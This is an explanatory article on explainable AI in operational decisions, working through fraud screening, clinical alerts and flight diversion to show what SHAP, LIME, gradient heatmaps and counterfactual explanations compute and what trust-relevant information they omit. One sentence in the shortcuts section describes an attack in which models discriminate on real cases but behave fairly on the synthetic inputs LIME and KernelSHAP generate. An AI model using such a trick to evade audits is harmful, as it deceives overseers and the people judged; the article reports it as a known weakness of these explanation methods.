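# Explainable AI in operational decisions: what explanations leave out and whether they help

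## How an AI recommendation enters a working decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that builds and tests methods for showing why an AI system produced a particular output. Much of its work concerns settings where a person makes a decision using an AI system's recommendation. For example, a doctor reads a scan with a suggested diagnosis beside it, or a caseworker opens a file with a risk score. The software often includes an explanation of the suggestion, on the assumption that this helps the user follow good advice and reject bad advice.

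The need to explain AI systems predates the term "explainable AI" (XAI). *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) points out that MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component. Systems of that generation reasoned by explicit rules, so a programmer could print the chain of steps as the explanation. Most current systems learn their behaviour from data instead. A random forest, for example, combines the outputs of many decision trees, so there is no short chain of steps to print. Many XAI methods, known as post-hoc methods, therefore run a second algorithm on the trained model to estimate what drove its output. Martens and colleagues note the irony of addressing one complicated technical layer by adding another.

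### One flagged payment

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, describe how a large online retailer screens card payments. A random forest gives each payment a fraud-risk score between 0 and 1000. The software automatically approves payments that score under 500 (82.1 percent of all transactions) and declines those that score above 617 (another 3.2 percent). A human fraud analyst reviews the payments in between, along with some that the retailer's own rules pick out. The analysts therefore see few easy cases, since most of the payments they review have intermediate scores. About 15 percent of the payments in the study were fraudulent.

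Suppose a payment scores 580. It joins the queue, and its wait depends on staffing. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, models such a queue as first come, first served, with a baseline team of six analysts who are busy 80 percent of the time. Some alerts expire before anyone reaches them.

When an analyst at the retailer opens the payment, the screen shows the score, the billing and shipping addresses, the goods, the location of the buyer's internet connection, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. In some versions, an explanation below these details lists the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they pushed it towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away. In an earlier experiment with the same analysts, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) turned the feature names into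 ordinary phrases and converted times from seconds into days. There were 111 features to choose from, so the explanation leaves out 105 of them.

The analyst then accepts the payment, rejects it, or escalates it to a senior colleague, who may investigate further or contact the customer. Escalation usually leads to the right answer, but Amarasinghe and colleagues estimate that it takes ten minutes of work.

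Wrongly accepting a payment and wrongly rejecting one cost the retailer different amounts. If the analyst accepts a fraudulent payment, the real cardholder disputes the charge, and the retailer loses the goods and pays a surcharge. Lax review may also attract more fraud. After consulting the analysts, the researchers set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the value of the payment. For a genuine payment that the analyst wrongly blocks, they assumed a 50 percent chance of losing the sale and a 10 percent chance of losing future business worth three times as much, which gives an expected cost of 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment's value. If escalation is ignored and *p* is the probability of fraud, rejecting costs less on average when 3*p* is greater than 0.8(1 − *p*). This happens when *p* exceeds roughly 21 percent, so an analyst can be right to reject a payment that is probably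 genuine. The six coloured lines do not show this cut-off.

They also compete for attention with everything else on the page. In the experiment by Jesus and colleagues, one retailer's analysts took between 43 and 60 seconds per decision on average, depending on what the screen showed. *PixSim* assumes a median of six minutes per case, though its documentation states that there is no public source for this number. The pace also changes with the season. The retailer's analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that managers adjust their targets, for instance around Black Friday. *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on card-fraud investigation, describes two further burdens, fatigue from constant alerts and the duty to document the evidence behind each finding. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) had already suggested that the time available helps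 determine what sort of explanation a task needs. A scientist may have hours to study a model's output, but a fraud analyst does not, nor does someone at a bedside or in a plant control room.

### Terms for what the analyst does

A *recommendation* is the label, score, diagnosis or proposed action that the AI system presents to the person. Here it is the score of 580. An *explanation* is information presented with the recommendation and meant to show why the system produced it.

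*Trust* is an attitude, whereas *reliance* is behaviour. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between psychological confidence in a system and practical dependence on it. An analyst may dislike the model but follow it because the queue is long, or generally think well of it but overrule it on a payment that looks odd. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to look at the analyst's decisions to measure reliance.

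*Appropriate reliance* means following recommendations when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong. *Overreliance* is following a wrong recommendation, and *underreliance* is rejecting a right one. More reliance is therefore not in itself an improvement. If a system is right 90 times in 100, a person who always follows it never underrelies but overrelies ten times. In practice, the person doesn't know which ten recommendations are wrong when making the decisions. If the system gives a score, such as 580, instead of a yes or no, an experimenter also has to decide what counts as following it.

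*Complementarity* means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. Suppose an analyst judges 80 of 100 payments correctly and a model judges 85 correctly. If together they get 83 right, the model has helped the analyst, but the retailer would have done better to let the model decide alone. Complementarity would require more than 85 correct judgments.

### Kinds of explanation

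The retailer's six lines are a *feature attribution*, an explanation that gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. For images, it appears as a heatmap. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the score would have fallen below 500 if the shipping and billing addresses had matched. An *example-based explanation* shows similar past cases, such as earlier orders and how they turned out. A *written rationale* gives reasons in sentences, and a language model can now produce one for almost any output.

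All of these usually serve as *local* explanations, which concern one output, such as why this payment scored 580. A *global* explanation describes the model as a whole, such as which features matter most across all payments. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected global explanations to suit scientific work and the search for bias, and local ones to suit cases where somebody must justify a specific decision. Decision-support screens mostly carry local explanations, which is understandable when the analyst has a minute to decide, but an explanation of one case doesn't show how reliable the system is across many.

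### What the field promised, and who uses it

The best-known statement of the aims of explainable AI (XAI) is in a 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. The goal was to enable end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to the retrospective *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021).

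DARPA's end user was someone who depends on a system's decisions or recommendations and so needs to understand the reasons for them. Its example was an intelligence analyst who receives suggestions from an algorithm that searches large amounts of data. The analyst must weed out false alarms and spend time checking some of the other suggestions. The fraud analyst is in a similar position, and DARPA expected effective explanations to help greatly with such work. Beyond explaining single outputs, it wanted users to learn a system's strengths and weaknesses, how it would behave in future, and perhaps how to correct its mistakes. On the programme's public page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA wrote confidently that new systems "will have the ability to explain their rationale".

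The word "appropriately" matters because trust is appropriate when it rises and falls with the quality of the advice. An explanation that merely made people more confident would miss the stated goal. The word is often left out. Gunning and colleagues, in the abstract of their retrospective, say the aim is to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Afroogh and colleagues, severe critics of the field, describe user trust as the programme's primary objective, although they too write of calibrating it.

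Turek's slide presentation on the programme, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, lists developers and regulators alongside end users as audiences for explanations. In practice, developers have been the main audience. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Feature attribution was the most common technique, and none of the interviewees reported deploying a global one. Some loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators saw explanations, but most often the reader was an engineer checking a model before release.

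The interviews suggest that one reason is that explanations often disagreed with what subject experts believed, partly because models pick up correlations with no causal basis. Such explanations help an engineer look for faults but are awkward to show a customer. Some methods were also too slow to run while a user waited, and others risked exposing private data.

Practice has changed since then, though it is hard to say how much. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, reports that practitioners increasingly adapt the output of LIME and SHAP, two widely used feature-attribution methods, for its readers. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, an interview study with 14 practitioners from 11 companies, found that they often used the same two methods to understand how models work. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues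 (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Debugging was a goal for 53 percent and raising trust for 59 percent, but 44 percent had difficulty explaining the results to end users, and 38 percent had trouble fitting explanations into a workflow. The sample is small, and people who like the methods may have been more likely to respond.

Part of the difficulty is that developers write explanations for other developers. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports experiments in which developers had to design explanations for people such as nurses and patients. Most produced explanations that those readers could not have followed, and a written policy requiring explanations did little to improve them.

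Staff may ignore an AI recommendation even when its explanation is clearly displayed. *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) describes a pricing tool that cost a large technology company five million dollars. The tool was 90 percent accurate and showed the three most important features and a confidence range next to each recommended price. Only 10 percent of the sales staff used it, and only 2 percent of those found it useful. Ehsan and colleagues attribute the failure largely to the social and organisational setting, which a list of features could not have fixed.

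### Three levels of evaluation

Whether an explanation is good depends on the test used to judge it, and Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the possible tests into three levels that researchers still use.

*Functionally grounded* evaluation uses only computation. The researcher measures a formal property of the explanation, usually *faithfulness*, which is how closely the explanation matches what the model did to reach its output. For the payment that scored 580, a researcher could alter the six listed features and check whether the score changes more than it does when six other features are altered. Such tests are inexpensive and repeatable, but they don't involve an analyst making a decision.

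*Human-grounded* evaluation gives people, often lay people, a simplified task. In forward simulation, a common version, participants see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output. A fraud analyst never has to do this because the score is already on the screen. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at forward simulation did not predict whether the explanations helped people with a real task.

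*Application-grounded* evaluation uses the real users, task, data and measure of success. It gives the most direct evidence but is the hardest to arrange; the retailer had only three analysts available. DARPA planned to run more demanding tests less often. Its developers could run automated tests as often as they liked, tests with paid online workers perhaps monthly, and intensive tests with people doing complex tasks once a year.

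Published research on explainability relies far more on tests that don't involve users than on user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56 percent of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, and 11 percent included any kind of user study. The count leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and found that 22 matched their own.

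A study with real users still needs the right comparison to show whether explanations help. Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues in which five anaesthetists judged, from records of past operations, whether a patient was at risk of low blood oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with an AI system that displayed its predictions and explanations than with their own knowledge alone. The experiment did not test *AI-only support*, in which people see the recommendation without an explanation, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions.

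The case of the analyst with the payment at 580 therefore raises two questions. What does the explanation leave out that would help the analyst decide whether to rely on the score? And does showing the explanation's six lines with the score lead to better decisions than showing the score alone?

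## What explanation methods compute and what they cannot show

The six lines beside the score of 580 come from one method's calculation, and another method would have calculated something different. SHAP, LIME and gradient methods produce feature attributions, while counterfactual search produces counterfactual explanations. All four start from a trained model and a single case, but none uses the true answer for that case, such as whether the payment was fraudulent. Much of what they cannot show follows from this.

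A model small enough to check by hand makes them easier to compare. Suppose a fraud score depends only on the value of the order in dollars and the number of failed attempts to pay:

score = 300 + 0.4 × order value + 60 × failed attempts

A 400-dollar order with two failed attempts scores 300 + 160 + 120 = 580. If orders average 200 dollars and 0.5 failed attempts, the average score is 410.

### Shapley values

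In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the idea to machine learning under the name SHAP. SHAP treats the features as the team and divides among them the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output.

The calculation starts from the average output, reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. The change can depend on which features came earlier, so the method averages over every possible order. With *M* features, the value for feature *i* is

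φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected output given only those features. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee showed that only these values meet three conditions: they add up to the gap, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

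For a linear model with independent features, the formula shrinks to the weight times the input's distance from its average:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

Order value therefore gets 0.4 × (400 − 200) = 80 points, and failed attempts get 60 × (2 − 0.5) = 90. Adding both to the average of 410 gives 580. The sequence in which the features are revealed makes no difference here, but it would if the model added 40 extra points for a large order combined with failed attempts. Compared with a reference payment that has neither, the feature revealed second would get all 40 extra points, so averaging over both sequences gives each feature 20 of them.

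SHAP's weak point is how it represents an absent feature. Most models cannot run with a gap in the input, so SHAP fills it with values from other payments. It can draw these values from all payments, which may create combinations that never occur, or only from payments that match on the known features, whose distribution is hard to estimate. The resulting attributions agree only if the features are independent. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that they can differ by any factor when features are perfectly correlated. Correlation can also make an explanation falsely alarming. Afroogh and colleagues describe models that seem to depend on race when they actually depend on age.

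Calculating exact values also takes a lot of computing, because the retailer's 111 features form about 2.6 × 10³³ subsets. KernelSHAP, one version of the method, tries only a sample of them, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to get exact values quickly.

### Local surrogate models

LIME imitates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. The algorithm makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the original model on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, with more weight on the copies that are closest to the case:

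minimise Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]², where π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

Here x is the case, z is an altered copy, f is the original model, g is the simple model, and D is a measure of distance. The parameter σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The simple model may use only a fixed number of features, and its coefficients are the explanation. Explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 copies took less than three seconds on a laptop.

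*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) explains that LIME's local imitation of a linear model resembles the model itself. In the two-feature example, LIME would therefore return numbers roughly proportional to the slopes, 0.4 and 60. These are different quantities from SHAP's 80 and 90 points, and they don't add up to the score.

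In its designers' own test, on simple models that used at most ten features per case, LIME found more than 90 percent of the features that mattered. But its explanations depend on how the algorithm picks the copies and how much they can differ from the original case. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method fairly robust to sampling noise, whereas *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that its results for the same case spread 2.5 to 4.6 times as widely as SHAP's. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that small changes in the sampling can give the same patient a different explanation.

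A straight line also approximates a model poorly where the model curves sharply. According to Afroogh and colleagues, explanations that imitate a model tend to be less accurate near its decision boundaries. This is a problem for the retailer's analysts because they mostly see payments with intermediate scores.

### Gradient heatmaps

The simplest heatmap shows how much the output would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. The inputs are the image and the network's score for one class, say "pneumonia". A single backward pass through the network gives the derivative of that score for every pixel, and the software colours each pixel by its size:

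heat at pixel i = | ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ |

A derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it understates an input's importance when the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x) = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ as an example. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output climbs from 0 to 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. A heatmap based on that slope would show x as nearly irrelevant, even though x accounts for the whole output.

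A method called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input:

heat at pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average slope along the line

In the example it gives the full 0.993. However, someone has to choose the baseline. A black image is a common choice, but a pixel that is already black then gets a score of zero whatever it contributes, because its distance from the baseline is zero. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which replacing a zero baseline with an average one could reverse the sign of most features' scores.

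### Counterfactual search

Counterfactual search leaves the model alone and changes the case. In the version that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, the inputs are the model, the case x and a desired output t. The algorithm looks for an altered case c that is close to x and has an output close to t:

minimise λ × [ f(c) − t ]² + distance(c, x)

A larger λ forces the output closer to t. Software can turn the resulting altered case into a sentence such as "the score would have been 500 if the order had been worth 200 dollars".

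That sentence is one of many possible answers. If the algorithm treats one dollar and one failed attempt as equal distances, the nearest case with a score of 500 has 1.33 fewer failed attempts and an amount lower by less than a cent. If it instead measures distance in standard deviations, say 200 dollars and one attempt, the nearest case has 0.48 fewer attempts and an amount 128 dollars lower. A usable tool would also have to restrict attempts to whole numbers. What the analyst reads therefore depends largely on how the designer defines a small change.

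A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would alter the model's score, but the same change may not alter what the model is trying to detect. A thief who splits the 400-dollar order in two lowers the score to 500, but both orders are still fraudulent. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A model may detect a genetic condition from a patient's behaviour, but treating the behaviour won't cure the condition.

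### The same explanation with different error rates

Suppose the retailer's software recommends accepting every payment that scores below 600. Two payments come in, each for 400 dollars with two failed attempts. The first is from a country where the retailer has sold for years and 90 percent of such recommendations are right. The second is from a new market where buyers behave differently and only 60 percent are right. The model's inputs do not include the country. Both payments score 580, and both explanations attribute 80 points to order value and 90 to failed attempts.

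If a recommendation to accept is wrong, the payment is fraudulent, so the chance of fraud is 10 percent for the first payment and 40 percent for the second. Given its costs, the retailer should reject a payment when the chance of fraud is above about 21 percent. The analyst should therefore follow the first recommendation and override the second, or at least escalate it.

SHAP cannot distinguish between the two payments because its formula contains the model, the inputs and the averages but no outcomes. The same is true of the other three methods. Adding the country as an input would help only if the model learned to use it. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) compares explanation methods and marks LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients as conveying neither uncertainty nor robustness. The analyst would know what to do with an error rate for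 each market, but that rate comes from counting past results, not from explaining the model.

### Credit for an unrelated feature

Attributions can also mislead people about the evidence in a case. Wilming and colleagues consider a target z that is either 1 or −1. One measurement contains the target plus a disturbance d, and the other contains only the disturbance:

x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

The disturbance is independent of the target, so x₂ alone predicts z no better than chance. But x₁ − x₂ equals z exactly, so it is the best model. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a *suppressor*.

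Suppose all the averages are zero. In a case with z = 1 and d = 3, x₁ is 4 and x₂ is 3, so the SHAP values are 4 and −3, and x₂ would look like substantial evidence against the conclusion. In another case, with z = 1 and d = −3, the SHAP values are −2 and 3. Now x₁, which carries all the information about the target, seems to count against the right answer, and only the unrelated x₂ seems to support it. Gradients and LIME also give weight to x₂, with coefficients of the same size for both features, and the nearest counterfactual on the decision boundary moves each feature by 0.5.

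Haufe and colleagues suggest how this might happen in medicine. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. But normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model needs the patient's age to tell whether a reading is unusual. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease may see it in the explanation and reject a sound model. This undermines the use Ribeiro and colleagues had in mind for LIME, in which a doctor decides whether to trust a flu diagnosis by checking the listed symptoms against medical knowledge. Similarly, a hiring model may put weight on an applicant's sex to remove its influence from other inputs.

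Whether the attribution is mistaken depends on its purpose. An engineer deciding which inputs to keep needs to know that the model uses x₂ and would do worse without it. Haufe and colleagues want a feature to count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Wilming and colleagues argue that people often assume such an association when they read that a feature is important, and someone deciding a case seems likely to do so.

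Some methods avoid the problem. One, called Pattern, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which in the example is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, as it should be. Researchers have since extended Pattern to non-linear models, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) brings causal knowledge about the data into the Shapley value. These methods need information about how the features relate to each other, which the model alone does not provide. The example is deliberately extreme, and Wilming and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the target.

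### When explanations disagree

The methods compute different things, so they can give different explanations for the same output, each correct by its own method's definition. In the two-feature model, an order worth the average of 200 dollars gets a SHAP value of zero for order value, but its LIME coefficient for order value is the same as for any other order.

Practitioners regularly find that explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found disagreement. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then showed conflicting pairs of explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would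 rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Researchers have not agreed on how to test explanations. A review by Timo Speith, included in *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI in 160 publications. Test results also conflict. In a study by Tomsett and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, the method that ranked highest on one measure of faithfulness often ranked lowest on another.

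*XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats disagreement between methods as a useful warning that an analyst should look harder at a case, since methods may diverge where features interact, data are scarce or the decision boundary curves. Sarpong and Commey argue more cautiously that a disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share the same baseline, definition of an absent feature and other settings. The 200-dollar order supports their view. SHAP and LIME disagree on it even though the model is a straight line and nothing about the case is unusual, so an analyst who took every disagreement as a warning would waste a lot of time.

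Explanations can also differ between models that make the same decisions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) applied the same explanation method to pairs of models that gave identical labels, using 24 datasets. In 35.4 percent of the pairs, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. In one example, both models rate a defendant as high risk, but the main reason is prior convictions in one and age in the other. Models that give the same labels can still give different scores, so some pairs may be less alike than they seem. Even so, the reason a defendant receives can depend on which of two types of model a developer chose.

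### Heatmaps from randomised networks

Sarpong and Commey's survey describes a simple check for heatmaps that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018. The check is to replace a trained network's weights with random values and compute the heatmap again. This erases what the network has learned, so a heatmap that reflects the learning should change a lot. In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained the network on shuffled labels.

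Two methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the first check because their heatmaps barely changed. Both modify the gradient as it passes back through the network, and the result can look like an outline of the objects in the picture. People may have found such heatmaps convincing because an outline of a dog looks sensible on top of a photograph of a dog, even if the network can no longer recognise dogs.

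Two other heatmap methods, plain gradients and integrated gradients, passed both checks. Results for Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses gradients from a late layer of the network, depend on the variant. Later critics have pointed out that the outcome also depends on the network, the dataset and the software, so a pass in one setting does not guarantee a pass in another. Sarpong and Commey regard the checks as a minimum, since a heatmap can pass both and still be useless for a practical task.

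Haufe and colleagues cite a controlled study in which explanation methods favoured visually striking parts of an image, whether these were informative, irrelevant or absent from the training data. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) mentions a recent experiment in which explanations looked reassuring even for untrained models.

### A faithful explanation of a wrong answer

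A perfectly faithful explanation would show exactly how the model reached its output, but the output could still be wrong.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran Google's Inception network on a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar. The network's first choice was "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32, ahead of "acoustic guitar" at 0.24. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which is a sensible reason to think of an electric guitar. The researchers wrote that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier even when the label is wrong, because it shows that the network is not behaving unreasonably. That is fair if an engineer is judging the network as a whole, but the explanation also gives a person who has to act on this label a good reason to believe a wrong answer.

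Anyone can read the two-feature fraud model's complete rule, and no explanation could be more faithful than the rule itself. Yet the rule does not show whether a 400-dollar order with two failed attempts is fraudulent, or how often such orders are.

Tests of faithfulness have the same limit. In the suppressor example, removing x₂ makes the model worse, so an explanation that credits x₂ passes.

Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations but accept that an explanation may be unable to justify an output. They argue that it can still contribute to a clinician's justification, especially when combined with information about the system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses. This is reasonable, but much of the justification then comes from that information. A faithful explanation helps most when the reader has independent grounds for doubting one of the reasons it gives. For instance,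 a doctor using a rule-based system like MYCIN could find a false rule in the printed chain and reject the conclusion.

### When an explanation exposes a shortcut

A good reason to use explanations is that they can reveal when a model has learned a shortcut, which is a pattern that works in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this by deliberately training a bad classifier. They chose 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the model learned to detect snow. They then showed ten predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations for the same pictures, only three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment had no control group,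 and a second look at the pictures may have helped, but the change is large.

Another of their classifiers separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on test data from the same source. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. On web pages from elsewhere, its accuracy fell to 57.3 percent, compared with 69 percent for a version trained without many of these words. The worse model had scored higher on the original test, but online workers with no training in machine learning could usually pick the better one from the explanations.

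An explanation can expose a shortcut only if it can represent it. Ribeiro and colleagues note that highlighted patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro", because the tint covers the whole image. The reader must also recognise the feature as illegitimate, which is easier with snow in a photograph than with one laboratory value among dozens. Hatherley and colleagues cite later work by Adebayo and colleagues in which explanations could fail to reveal shortcuts. A developer can also hide a shortcut on purpose. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained models to discriminate on real cases but produce unbiased outputs on the artificial cases that LIME and KernelSHAP generate.

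Finding a shortcut also helps a developer, who can retrain the model, more than it helps a user with one case to decide. The user still has to work out whether this particular output is wrong, and a model that uses a shortcut can still be right, as it was for eight of the ten wolf and husky photographs. With a photograph, the user can easily check by looking at the animal and ignoring the snow. Similarly, when an explanation highlights a mismatch between two addresses, a fraud analyst may find that they differ because the order is a gift. Without a way to check, the analyst cannot tell whether a strange feature in the explanation is a shortcut or a suppressor that makes the score more accurate.

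## What people need to know before they act on a recommendation

A person can check a single reason in an explanation by, for example, comparing two addresses or looking at the animal in a photograph. But deciding whether to follow the recommendation takes much more information, most of which lies outside the model's calculation, so even a perfect account of the inputs would omit it. *Trust-relevant information* is anything that should change how much a person relies on a particular recommendation, such as the system's error rate on similar cases.

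In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed Australian critical-care staff a prototype tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will trigger the hospital's existing early-warning system. Beside the prediction, the screen lists the three factors that contributed most to it.

### Past accuracy and unfamiliar cases

Suppose a tool of this kind catches 80 percent of the patients who are about to deteriorate and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. On a general ward, where 50 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate, it flags 40 of them and 95 patients who stay stable, so about 30 percent of its alarms are right. In a high-dependency unit, where 300 of every 1,000 deteriorate, it flags 240 of them and 70 others, so about 77 percent of its alarms are right. Nurses in both units could see the same three factors on the screen,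 and a hospital-wide average would mislead them both. One of the doctors in the Australian interviews similarly wanted proof that the system worked in the same type of hospital, with similar electronic records.

It is hard to decide which cases count as similar. A narrower group fits the patient better but contains fewer past alarms. If the hospital has had only ten alarms for patients like this one, and three were correct, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share of correct alarms runs from 7 to 65 percent.

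A past record is also a poor guide when the new case is unlike the old ones. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, studied a model that predicts whether a COVID-19 patient needs a hospital bed. All the patients came from the emergency room of one hospital in Pavia, in northern Italy. A doctor in another country, or one treating a vaccinated patient years later, would want to know that. SHAP would still produce an orderly chart for such a patient, because its formula works for any values. A long bar on the chart might reflect an extreme blood result, or one that is merely above average but important to the model.

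Such drift seems to be common. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study of British intelligence work, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) cite research by Vela and colleagues in which models got worse over time in 91 percent of cases, as new data grew less like the training data. Hughes, Carter and colleagues give the example of a system trained on old military intelligence, which might repeat historical assessments and misjudge a current threat.

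### Missing data and outside knowledge

Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, showed pilots two mock-ups of software for choosing another airport after a passenger has a heart attack. They then asked the pilots to imagine that political disturbances had put the best-rated airport inside a no-fly zone that the software had no data about. An explanation could correctly mention the short flight, the good weather and the nearby hospital, even though the pilot could not land there.

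Data can also go out of date during a flight. One pilot pointed out that a mechanical fault may increase fuel consumption, in which case the software must recalculate everything that depends on fuel.

Missing data is harder to notice when the software fills it in. Many systems replace a missing value with the average. In a linear model with independent features, SHAP then gives that feature a value of zero, as it would for a patient whose test came back average, so the reader can't distinguish an average result from a test that nobody did. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives an example of software that discloses missing data. The software suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease based on their age and daily step count, and it shows the clinician how many days of step data are missing. Without that number, a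 clinician might mistake missing step data for a sign that the patient's lungs were failing.

People also know things that the model has no record of. A pilot told Storath and colleagues that he had once decided against a second approach in bad weather partly because his passengers felt so unwell. Staff in children's intensive care wanted the Australian tool to take account of parents' concerns, and child-welfare workers often know things about a family that are not in any database.

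People who add their own knowledge to a recommendation need to know whether the model has already counted it. If a nurse takes an alarm more seriously because the patient is breathing fast, she may be counting the breathing rate twice. If she notices that the patient has become confused, and the tool has no input for confusion, she has new evidence. She can't tell which case applies from a list of the top three factors, because a factor missing from the list may have contributed a little or may never have been an input. A list of everything the model uses would be more helpful than a ranking of what mattered most.

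### The predicted quantity and the cost of errors

The Australian tool predicts that another alarm will go off. This helps clinicians decide whom to check, but they also have to find out what is wrong and whether treatment would help. One nurse wanted the screen to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, instead of pointing to a temperature or a heart rate.

The Pavia model has a less visible problem of the same kind. Its developers treated doctors' decisions during the pandemic to admit patients or send them home as the correct answers. If beds were short, some doctors may have sent home patients they would normally have admitted, and the model would have learned to predict "Home" for similar patients. A doctor who sees "Home" beside a patient's name could easily think the patient would be safe there. Showing that age and a blood marker drove the prediction does not correct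 that misunderstanding.

Finally, the person has to know what each possible mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the problem is real, F the cost of acting when it is not, and M the cost of failing to act when it is. If acting in time prevents the harm, it costs less on average to act when

p > F / (F + M)

With the retailer's figures, this gives 0.8 / 3.8, which is the 21 percent cut-off for rejecting a payment. On the general ward, 30 percent of alarms are right, so a nurse should go to the bedside if missing a deteriorating patient is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless visit, which it surely is. The same alarm would not justify giving a drug with dangerous side effects. A senior doctor in the Australian study similarly trusted the system to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose.

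Each false alarm also does more harm when there are many of them. The clinicians warned of alarm fatigue, in which staff who have answered too many false alarms stop taking any alarm seriously. The nurse on the general ward, who gets 95 false alarms for every 40 real ones, might reach that point quickly.

### Performance, process and purpose

Automation researchers had terms for much of this well before explainable AI became a field. Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in automation* that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for people to understand the automation completely. They describe three kinds of information that can support that trust. *Performance* is what the system does and how reliably. *Process* is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether they intended its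 current use.

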